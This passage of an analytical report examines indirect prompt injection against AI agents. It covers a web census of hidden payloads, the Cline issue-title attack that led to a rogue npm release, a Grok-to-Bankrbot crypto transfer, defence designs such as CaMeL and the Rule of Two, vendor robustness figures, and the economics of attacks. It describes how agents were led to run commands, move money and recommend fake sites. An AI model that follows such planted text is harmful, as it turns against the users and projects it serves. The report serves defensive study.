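The structure itself does seem to help, though failed trials could explain part of that drop. Two of the structured formats, the page's HTML code and the server's raw response, are much longer than the others, and the models failed to produce a usable answer in 20% and 26% of trials with them. Leaving out those trials only raises the rates for the two formats to about 1.4% and 0.3%. The structure may help by showing the model that the text was hidden. But in six trials the model pointed out the injection and followed it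 anyway.

About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. Only one of the four formats, the one with the server's raw response, includes headers, and models almost never complied in that format. Software that passes only the page's text to a model leaves these injections out.

With injections on eight pages per million and a compliance rate of 1.6%, an assistant summarising random pages from Common Crawl would follow an injection about once every eight million pages, usually producing a spoiled summary. This is only a rough estimate of the background rate, because real assistants don't pick pages at random and the trials gave rare wordings as much weight as common ones. It doesn't cover an attacker who tests a payload and puts it where a particular agent will read it.

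On GitHub, the 24 attacks on projects' own agents had a good chance of being read, since such agents often start automatically when someone opens an issue. Nakibly and Babo couldn't see what those agents did, so they replayed the 43 attacks offline, using five models as the targeted agent. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks. That result is more worrying because a project that sorts thousands of issues has a reason to use such a model to save money. No attack succeeded once the researchers had removed the hidden comments.

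In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, Monperrus (2026) tried to observe visitors to a real website. For 11 days in April 2026, pages on his site contained one of three prompts in tiny white text. Each prompt asked an AI reader to open a certain address and include in the request the reader's own name and a code identifying the prompt. A request with both would have been good evidence that a model had understood and followed the instruction.

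Monperrus received 48 outside requests. Eleven contained the code, and none contained both the code and a real name. Most of the 11 came from visitors identifying themselves as the crawlers of OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu, which collect pages in bulk. Monperrus counts these as partial successes. But a simple program that opens everything that looks like a link would produce much the same requests, and some of them still had the blank placeholder for the name. He explains the visits of another crawler, Bytespider, this way.

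The experiment therefore produced no clear case of a model following the hidden text. It also can't show how often models follow such text, because nobody knows how many models read the page and did nothing. It ended when an unknown person noticed the text and reported it to the hosting company as a policy violation.

### The Cline case

The best-documented case of real damage involves Cline, a popular coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI agent on GitHub to deal with incoming issues. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness in this setup, explained that each new issue started a copy of Claude with access to the project and a broad set of tools (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Any GitHub user could trigger it, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that its tools let it run commands and edit files.

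The prompt injection was a single step, in which the attacker wrote instructions into the title of an issue and the agent ran them. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the ordinary software flaws that the rest of the attack used. The agent had far broader permissions than it needed to sort issues. An attacker could use them to tamper with a cache of reusable files that the project's publishing jobs also used. When a publishing job loaded the altered files, the attacker could steal its credentials. Those credentials were for nightly test versions, but they also gave access to Cline's normal releases.

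On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish a false update, version 2.3.0, on npm. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that installing the update also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent that Zhang and colleagues later used in their worm experiments. The update changed nothing else, and OpenClaw isn't malicious. It was available for about eight hours before the maintainers withdrew it and revoked the token.

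The compromised Cline update was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of affected people is probably lower, since automated systems also download packages and one person can download the same package several times. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. So the update reached real computers, but the harm was an unwanted program with a lot of access, and the attacker could have installed something much worse.

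The advisory establishes the stolen token and the unauthorised release, but the link to prompt injection comes from outside researchers. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to issue 8904, whose title contained the injection. Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of the project. He says in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* that another person found his test and used it against the real project.

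Khan published his findings on 9 February and says the vulnerable agent was no longer a danger after that date. If the attacker got the token through that agent, the token must still have worked eight days later. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says Khan never received a quick reply to his earlier warnings. Such a reply might have prevented the release.

The case is strong evidence that a prompt injection can start a serious attack, but weaker evidence that injections themselves scale. In terms of *E* = *N* × *f* × *c*, a single encounter was enough, in which one model followed one payload. The thousands of downloads came from the access that the stolen token gave the attacker. The developers who installed the update didn't need an AI to read anything, because npm delivered it like any other update. Khan estimated that the same weakness could have put malware in front of millions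 of developers.

Nakibly and Babo's census wouldn't have counted this attack because it covers only hidden text, and an issue's title is visible to everyone. Hiding the payload is useful when a person might read it before the agent does, but here the agent started as soon as the issue was opened.

### Other reported losses

In May 2026, an attacker reportedly used X's chatbot Grok to take about $200,000 in cryptocurrency. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, Grok had an associated wallet, and a separate AI system called Bankrbot could move money out of it. The attacker first sent the wallet a digital membership token, which expanded what Bankrbot would let the wallet do. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass the result to Bankrbot. The translation was an order to transfer 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency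 DRB, and Bankrbot carried it out.

Bankrbot treated text from Grok as an order from the wallet's owner, although a stranger had written it. This resembles the experiments by Chang and colleagues in which one agent trusted text because it came from another. But the attack also depended on an ordinary design flaw that let a stranger widen the wallet's permissions by sending it a gift, and the transfer apparently had no effective limit.

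The loss involved one wallet. The evidence is weaker than for Cline, because the article relies on another entertainment site and quotes neither company. Cryptocurrency transfers are public, so the movement of the tokens should be easy to check. The $200,000 figure is less certain, because selling that many units of a small currency can push down its price.

The planted AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found in October 2026 was also a real attack, but it failed. Help Net Security reports that Forever's software stopped the malicious package from being installed. Nobody has confirmed a loss, and the only account comes from Forever itself. EchoLeak had even less effect outside the laboratory, since Microsoft knew of no use against customers before the fix.

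Successful attacks could easily go unreported. In the Cline case, an outsider could trace the theft because the issue title and the false release were public. But someone who gets a planted recommendation in a private chat may never suspect anything. A company that discovers a stolen password may not find out that an email to its assistant was the cause. The small number of confirmed losses is therefore better evidence against large attacks that thousands of victims would probably notice than against small thefts that leave no public trace. Attackers may also be holding back because of the cost.

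## How far do defences reduce the success of attacks?

Defences may also help explain why so few losses are known. Developers train models to resist payloads, which lowers *f*, the chance that a model follows one. They add filters that check for suspicious text before the model reads it, or for suspicious actions before the software carries them out. They also restrict what an agent can do, so that a model that follows a payload can't do much harm, which lowers *c*.

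### Training models to rank instructions

Developers want a model to give most authority to the system prompt, then to the user, and least to material such as web pages and emails. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI taught a model this ranking. The researchers generated conversations in which lower-ranked text contained an instruction. They trained the model to follow the instruction if it fitted the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as though it weren't there if it conflicted with them. So if a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the model should just summarise the email.

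This training needs a large supply of varied attacks. OpenAI now gets many of them from GPT-Red, the attacking model that found the self-replicating injections. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that GPT-Red trains together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

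In a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it hadn't trained on, whereas people had succeeded in only a small share of them. OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that was running a real vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50, offer an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order.

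Training against GPT-Red has made OpenAI's models better at resisting its attacks. GPT-Red's forged-reasoning attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In its own tests, OpenAI found no drop in the model's general ability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

It is less clear how well the training works against other attackers. Ye and colleagues distinguished between a model that treats web pages as having no authority and one that recognises familiar attacks, and training on GPT-Red's attacks could produce either. When Anthropic ran Gray Swan's payloads on Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, about 60 times the 0.05% rate for GPT-Red's direct injections. The comparison is loose because Gray Swan's attacks were indirect, but it does show that the 0.05%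 rate can't be used to predict how often an attack in a stranger's web page would succeed.

### Filters on inputs and actions

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that looks for signs of an attack. An input filter reads a web page or email before or while the main model does, and can block it or add a warning. An output filter checks what the agent is about to do, so it can catch an attack whose wording looked innocent if the action looks wrong.

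Anthropic uses probes to check what Claude reads and a separate classifier to review risky actions before the software carries them out, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines a filter called Prompt Shields with "spotlighting". Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for example by putting a special character between its words, so that the model can tell more easily where that text begins and ends. Developers can also add a warning to the system prompt, but in the AgentWorm experiments this slowed the self-replicating prompts and did not stop them.

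Anthropic has tested several Claude models with and without its extra safeguards:

| Model and setting | What the attacker could do | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, web browser | Attacks in 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | One attempt, adaptive attack | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
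| Opus 4.5, web browser | 100 attempts per environment, adaptive attack | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% of attempts |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests, based on the Opus 5 result, that this problem might be over in Anthropic's own software. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but the true success rate in such scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result also covers only attacks like the ones tested.

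According to figures VentureBeat took from the Opus 4.6 system card, the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards. On a graphical interface, where the model works by looking at a screen and clicking, a persistent attacker succeeded more often than not with safeguards on. The robustness of a model or a filter in one product therefore doesn't carry over to another. VentureBeat similarly reports that Opus 4.8 was much less resistant in a browser than in coding.

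The quality of the filter also matters. Anthropic tested two generations of safeguards for its browser extension. The old safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the new ones lowered it to 1.4%. On Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8% to 10.8% with the old safeguards and to 1.9% with the new ones.

A filter that blocks more attacks will usually block more legitimate work too. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *AgentDojo*, a set of 97 tasks for agents that handle work such as email, banking and travel. One filter cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to about 8%. But even when there was no attack, the agent completed only about 41% of its tasks with the filter on, compared with 69% without it. That filter is old and newer ones are probably much better. Still, a filter's success rate against attacks means little unless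 the developer also reports how often it blocks legitimate work.

Attackers can also word payloads to get past a filter. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter because it read like an ordinary business request. Output filters can similarly miss harmful actions that look normal. For example, sending a file to a new address may be theft or what the user asked for.

### Limiting what the agent can do

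Training and filters both depend on a model judging text correctly. Some designs avoid this by using ordinary software to control what the agent can do once it has read untrusted content.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, is the best-known example. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting", and adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the shared meeting notes. An attacker with access to the notes has added text telling the assistant to send the document to a different address. CaMeL handles the request like this:

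1. One model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that will fetch the notes, find Bob's address and the document's name in them, fetch the document and email it to that address. This model never sees the notes, so the attacker can't change the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it fetches the notes, it attaches labels recording where they came from and who is allowed to read them.
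3. A second model reads the notes and returns an address and a document name. It has no tools. If the planted text tells it to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because it can't delete anything and the program contains no such step.
4. The planted text may still trick this model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter doesn't know that the address is wrong, but it does know that the address came from the notes and not from the user.
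5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a rule written in advance. The rule might be that a document can go only to people who already have permission to read it. The attacker doesn't have permission, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

In 2023, Willison proposed a two-model design that protects the plan but not the values that fill it in, such as an address. CaMeL uses labels and rules to deal with a wrong address.

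On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent with no defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. But its protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Even if an injected instruction fools the second model, which reads the untrusted text, CaMeL still won't send an email to someone its rules exclude.

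CaMeL's guarantee is only as good as its rules, which someone has to write for every tool. The guarantee also doesn't cover false information. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that recommends a nonexistent business, CaMeL will pass on the recommendation, because doing so involves no forbidden action. An attacker could also make the assistant send someone the wrong document, as long as that person was allowed to read it.

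Two other problems come from how people work. Users often want to share a document with someone who doesn't have access yet, so the interpreter will interrupt normal work to ask for approval, and people who see many such questions tend to start approving them without reading. Some requests also can't be planned in advance. If the user says "do whatever my manager asks for in her latest email", the plan has to come from the email, and the agent is useful because it follows instructions in what it reads.

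#### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most developers won't build anything as elaborate as CaMeL, but they can still choose which abilities to combine. In 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data. EchoLeak exploited all three in Copilot, which could search internal files, read a stranger's email and put an image in its answer that sent the data out. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the theft.

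The trifecta is about theft, and an attacker may prefer to delete files or buy something. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore uses a broader version. According to the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

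If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what the agent does.

An email assistant that reads all incoming messages, searches the user's mailbox and sends replies has all three. The developer could let it write drafts that the user sends, or let it read only messages from trusted senders. Either change makes the assistant less convenient, and this loss is harder to measure than CaMeL's seven percentage points, because the task still gets done, with the user doing some of it.

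Willison generally liked the rule but objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. The agent that sorted Cline's issues had both abilities.

Splitting work between sessions is safe only if no untrusted text carries over. For example, an agent could research something on the web, close that session and start a new one with access to the user's files. A saved memory or an instruction file could bring the payload into the second session, which would then have all three properties without anyone noticing.

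Developers are also adding simpler limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has released an open-source sandbox, whose code security teams can inspect. OpenAI's Safe Url, which checks outgoing data, covers ChatGPT's browser, research agent and apps, according to Blockchain News. Such limits help even when a payload has completely deceived the model.

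### The newest test results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. (Anthropic has since released two newer models, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes.)

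Opus 5's results from July are therefore a fair guide to what Opus 5.5 can resist. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the main ones, which come from the same 1,130 Gray Swan attacks as Sol's 3.1%. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. It was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

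OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after Opus 5, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier in the year. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% against Sol.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, because Sol's rate was 27.0% on the set OpenAI used for Astra and 20.0% on the set used for Opus 5. OpenAI's set was probably harder, or the setup was different. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was a little under a third, which would still put Opus 5 ahead. This comparison is rough, since each company reported on its own model and the safeguards were not the same.

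Both tests replayed fixed attacks from earlier contests, which the developers may have trained on. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and can change the payload in response to it, is a harder test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

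In OpenAI's internal tests, which use attacks from GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. These figures are averages per query and don't measure what a persistent attacker could achieve. Astra also trained against the same kind of attacker, so these results are weaker evidence than Gray Swan's. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them.

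Small models are also getting better at resisting prompt injection, which matters because companies use them for cheap, repetitive work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan set, it was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it used a graphical interface.

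Not everyone gets such low figures. The security company PromptArmor tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection, so it has an interest in finding successful attacks, just as developers have an interest in reporting few. The length of its tasks is realistic, though. An agent that works for hours reads many more documents than one that handles a single email, and each document gives an attacker another chance.

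### What happens when the attacker tries again

A low success rate per attempt can still be a high one overall. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5%, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 39% of the time. After 139 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about half. Sending 139 emails is easy, so on this calculation a model that resists 99.5% of attacks would give its user very little protection against a determined attacker.

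However, real attempts are often not independent. The Decoder reports how often attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark when attackers had more attempts. The right-hand column shows what the formula predicts from the success rate for a single attempt.

| Attempts | Observed success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

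The formula predicts almost certain success within 100 attempts, but the attacks failed in more than a third of cases, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. A model may be easy to fool when the payload resembles its current task, but almost impossible to fool when it contains an absurd request. After the attacker succeeds in the easy cases, most further attempts are on the hard ones.

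A simple model fits the figures surprisingly well. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of cases, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the rest. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. Other patterns could produce the same numbers, so this doesn't prove that 37% of cases are immune, but it shows how attacks can succeed quickly in some situations and keep failing in others.

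Repeated attacks on the newer models also succeed less often than the formula predicts, though the gap is smaller. For Opus 5, with a single-attempt success rate of 0.2%, the formula predicts a 3.0% success rate within 15 attempts, and the observed rate was 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, with a single-attempt rate of 0.5%, it predicts 7.2%, and the observed rate was 5.5%. On the graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. If attempts had been independent, 24 of them would have given an attacker a 99% chance of success, but the observed success rate was 78.6% even after 200.

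If cases differ in difficulty and the attempts within each case are independent, the formula can only overestimate the average chance of success. But it can underestimate that chance when an attacker learns from each failure, because it doesn't account for the attacker having a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. Tests that replay fixed attacks don't measure this improvement either.

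The calculation is different for an attacker who wants many victims and doesn't care who they are. If 100 people's assistants each have a 0.5% chance of following a payload, the expected number of victims is 0.5. Correlation between users doesn't change that average, but it makes the results more extreme, with no victims most of the time and a great many occasionally.

### Can a provider protect everyone at once?

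In December 2025 OpenAI said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Some attacks still succeed even in Anthropic's best results, and a provider can't test every possible payload in advance.

An imperfect defence can still stop a large-scale attack. As Willison has pointed out, a provider with millions of users can look for new attack patterns across all of them. If the same odd sentence turns up in thousands of conversations, followed each time by an attempt to send data to the same address, the provider can block both for every user at once. An attacker who needs many victims has to use a payload many times, and each use gives the provider a chance to find it. Email providers deal with spam in much the same way.

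How much blocking a payload helps depends on how quickly the provider does it. Suppose assistants read a payload 10,000 times a day and follow it 1% of the time, so that the attack succeeds 100 times a day. It will have succeeded about four times if the provider blocks the payload after an hour, and 6,000 times if the provider takes 60 days.

There is little public evidence on how long providers take to fix flaws. The known repair times, about four months for EchoLeak and up to about two for ShadowLeak, are far too long to stop an attack under way. But researchers had reported both flaws privately, so these times may not indicate how fast a provider would act in an emergency.

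Cline's maintainers took about eight hours to withdraw the false release in an actual attack. The release was an ordinary software package, which is much easier to identify than a paragraph that an attacker can reword.

Providers already monitor their services on a large scale. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system, in use since June, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after answering. It runs on much of Claude's traffic. On Fable 5, it finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. But the system looks for misuse by users, not attacks on them, and it flags conversations for later review but does not block them.

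OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra outside the company for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. This monitoring might also catch an agent following a payload, since sending private files to a stranger would look suspicious whatever the cause. Neither company has published figures for how quickly its monitoring finds an injection or how soon afterwards users are safe.

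Providers also can't fix everything centrally. Many people run open models on their own computers, where no provider sees the traffic or can install a filter. Fixing the service doesn't undo what an attack has already changed, such as the settings that Codex altered after it read the planted file in the Downloads folder. An attacker who sends a differently worded email to each of 20 executives gives the provider no repeated pattern to find, but has to do far more work per victim than someone who plants one text for everybody.

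## When would a mass attack be worth the attacker's effort?

A mass attack has to bring in more than it costs, even though planting one text for every victim takes little work per victim. Long before language models, researchers at Microsoft argued that many technically possible attacks are unprofitable.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley try to explain why most internet users get through the year unharmed even though many take few precautions. They argue that security experts usually judge a system by its weakest point, but someone attacking a million people can't look for each person's weakest point. The attacker has to pick a method that earns more across all the targets than it costs in total. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far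 more than the information is worth.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, gives a break-even rule. Suppose a share *d* of the targets are viable, meaning that attacking them yields a net gain *G*, and that attacking anyone else loses the cost of the attempt, *C*. Attacking everyone is profitable only if

$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

If 1% of targets are viable, each viable one has to bring a net gain of more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. The rule also helps explain the scam in the title. The emails cost almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long exchange that the scammer has to handle personally. A story that most people find ridiculous puts off those who would have dropped out later, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible.

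Prompt injection avoids some of this work. An agent that ignores the planted text takes up none of the attacker's time, and one that follows it may make the payment itself. This makes prompt injection more like spam, which Herley treats as an exception because each attempt costs almost nothing.

An attacker who steals something other than money has to do more work to turn it into money. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the example of bank passwords. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice, so the number of mules thieves can recruit limits the business, rather than the number of passwords they can steal.

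### What goes into the account

The attacker's profit can be written as

$$\text{profit} = E \times (v - m) - K$$

*E* is the number of completed attacks, *v* is the value taken in each, and *m* is the cost of turning that value into usable money. *K* covers everything else, such as writing, testing and placing the payload, and tailoring it to particular products. Detection lowers *E* if a provider blocks the payload, and lowers *v* if a card company reverses the payments.

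Testing can be very cheap. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a study by the security company Bitsight of posts on 16 criminal forums. One reseller offered the open model GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service. At the reseller's price, 10,000 tests of 20,000 input tokens each would cost about $11. Testing against Claude or GPT costs more, unless the attacker has stolen someone's access key. One hacking tool advertised on these forums already runs on stolen keys, so the keys' owners pay for its use.

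A real scam gives an idea of *v*. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website documenting a fake Python library. Hidden text told agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and explained how to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. The page was full of keywords to make it rank highly in searches for help installing software. The same attacker had ten code repositories linking to similar websites.

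### A worked example

Suppose agents read a page like this a million times, follow the payload 0.5% of the time, and are able to pay in 1% of those cases. That would produce 50 payments of $3, or $150. If the attacker spent $1,000 on the whole operation and could keep the money at no further cost, they would lose $850. Only the $3 comes from a real case, and a million readings is probably generous for such an obscure page.

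The attacker loses $850. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Completed payments | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $150 | −$850 |
| 10 million readings | 500 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Agents follow the payload 50% of the time | 5,000 | $15,000 | $14,000 |
| 50% of the agents that follow it can pay | 2,500 | $7,500 | $6,500 |
| Each payment is $500 | 50 | $25,000 | $24,000 |
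| The attack costs nothing | 50 | $150 | $150 |
| A provider blocks the payload after one day of a planned 30 | about 2 | $5 | −$995 |

Herley's rule gives the same break-even point. The attack costs a tenth of a cent per reading, so one reading in 3,000 has to end in a $3 payment, but only one in 20,000 does. The cost per reading falls as the number of readings rises, because the attacker spends most of the $1,000 before any agent reads the page.

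The attacker can save at most $1,000 by cutting costs, so cheaper tools alone won't make the attack a good business. Income is the product of four factors, so doubling any one of them doubles income. How much income could grow depends on how far each factor could realistically rise.

An attacker who tests payloads first and finds one that works on a particular model could greatly raise the chance of it being followed. But even if every agent obeyed, a million readings would bring in only $30,000, because an obedient agent is worth an average of three cents (a 1% chance of a $3 payment). If half of the obedient agents could pay and each payment were $100, an obedient agent would be worth $50, and the attack would bring in $250,000 even with the original 0.5% chance of being followed. The result therefore depends most on how much an obedient agent can hand over before a person or a spending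 limit stops it.

Asking for larger payments would not necessarily earn the attacker more, because fewer agents can make them without approval. A Zscaler researcher said in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the attacker may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Zscaler tested the scam on its own agent with 26 models, and four of them paid. The test agent had no spending limit and was instructed to work independently, so the result is weak evidence of how many real agents would pay.

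Fifty payments per payload is also an average. Success tends to be correlated between users of the same model, so an attacker might get nothing from nine payloads and 500 payments from the tenth.

Tailoring the payload to each product makes sense only if the extra income covers the work. Suppose adapting the payload to an assistant that accounts for 100,000 of the readings costs $500 and raises the payload's chance of being followed from 0.5% to 5%. The attacker gains 45 payments, worth $135 at $3 each or $2,250 at $50 each. Developers could make tailoring less worthwhile by varying installations, for example by giving their tools different names. Herley points to a similar defence in ordinary software, which randomises programs' memory layout so that an attacker must adapt the attack to each machine.

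### Promotion, theft and attacks on one organisation

Promoting a product avoids most of the difficulties with payments. The assistant only has to mention the product, which needs no special permission, and the buyer pays willingly. Models may also repeat a planted recommendation more readily than they obey a planted command. Suppose a recommendation gets into 20% of a million answers, near the low end of the results with edited Reddit threads. If one in 1,000 users who see it buys the product, and each sale earns $10, the promoter makes $2,000, twice the assumed cost of the scam. Unlike a thief, a real business can also do this under its own name, as the companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons did.

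Fraudsters can use promotion too. Zscaler found a website that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text telling assistants to rank it as the official site. An attacker who gets people to such a site can try to deceive them in the usual ways, without needing an agent that can make payments. But none of the 26 models tested accepted the fake site when they also had the real one to compare it with. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the real one was missing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it saw the fake page alone.

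Stealing from many people is harder to make profitable. Herley (2016) reports that a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Small thefts need many victims, and Herley points out that attacks on millions of people are easy to notice and alert both defenders and rival criminals. Large thefts are more likely to need someone's approval. Stolen data may have to be sorted and sold, but some is easier to use. A thief who steals a key to an AI service can immediately charge their own computing to the key's owner, and coding agents often work on computers that hold such keys.

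A tailored attack on one organisation costs much more per target. If preparation costs $20,000 and the attack has a 10% chance of success, the attacker breaks even when success is worth $200,000, which is plausible for a company's confidential files or control of its software. According to Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), such an attack pays only if value is concentrated in a few targets and the attacker can see which ones they are.

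An attacker has to identify targets that are valuable and that the attack will work on. Herley (2012) remarks that attacking the world's hundred richest people is no sure way to get rich. If one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker has to find a feature about 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest.

That is usually very difficult, but public software projects on GitHub often supply such a feature in configuration files that show which agent they run, what triggers it and which tools it has. Some of the attackers in Nakibly and Babo's census had evidently read these files. A tailored attack can also reach many people if the target is a supplier, as in the Cline case.

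Someone who finds a payload that beats a well-defended model has a good reason to save it for a few valuable targets. Mass use would probably get it blocked quickly, while limited use might keep it working for months. If attackers think this way, the best payloads are the least likely to turn up in a search of the public web.

### Tools for sale

Criminals can now buy software that writes injections for them. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported this in August, but its claims come from research that the security company Proofpoint published in July, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

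Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant asked to summarise the day's meetings may read the hidden instructions as part of an agenda.

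Proofpoint saw the advertisements and examples of what the tools produce, but reports no victims. It calls the methods experimental and has not seen hidden instructions in email used regularly or on a large scale. In one PDF, the instruction to send away all spreadsheets was in a part of the file that an agent may never process.

The advertisements are good evidence that sellers expect customers, but weak evidence that those customers make money. At $3 per victim, a buyer would need 50 payments a month to cover the subscription. Herley (2016) thinks that people who sell infrastructure and services to other criminals probably capture much of the value in cybercrime, so a seller can profit from a tool that hardly works.

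Bitsight found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP (the standard for connecting agents to tools) rose by 67% between February and August 2026 on the 16 forums it examined. This figure combines all three subjects, and AI agents and MCP have many uses besides prompt injection.

### Forecasts

Google expects indirect injection attempts to become more numerous and more sophisticated in the near future because the costs and benefits for attackers are changing. These attacks used to be difficult, and a compromised assistant often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers are using their own agents to cut costs.

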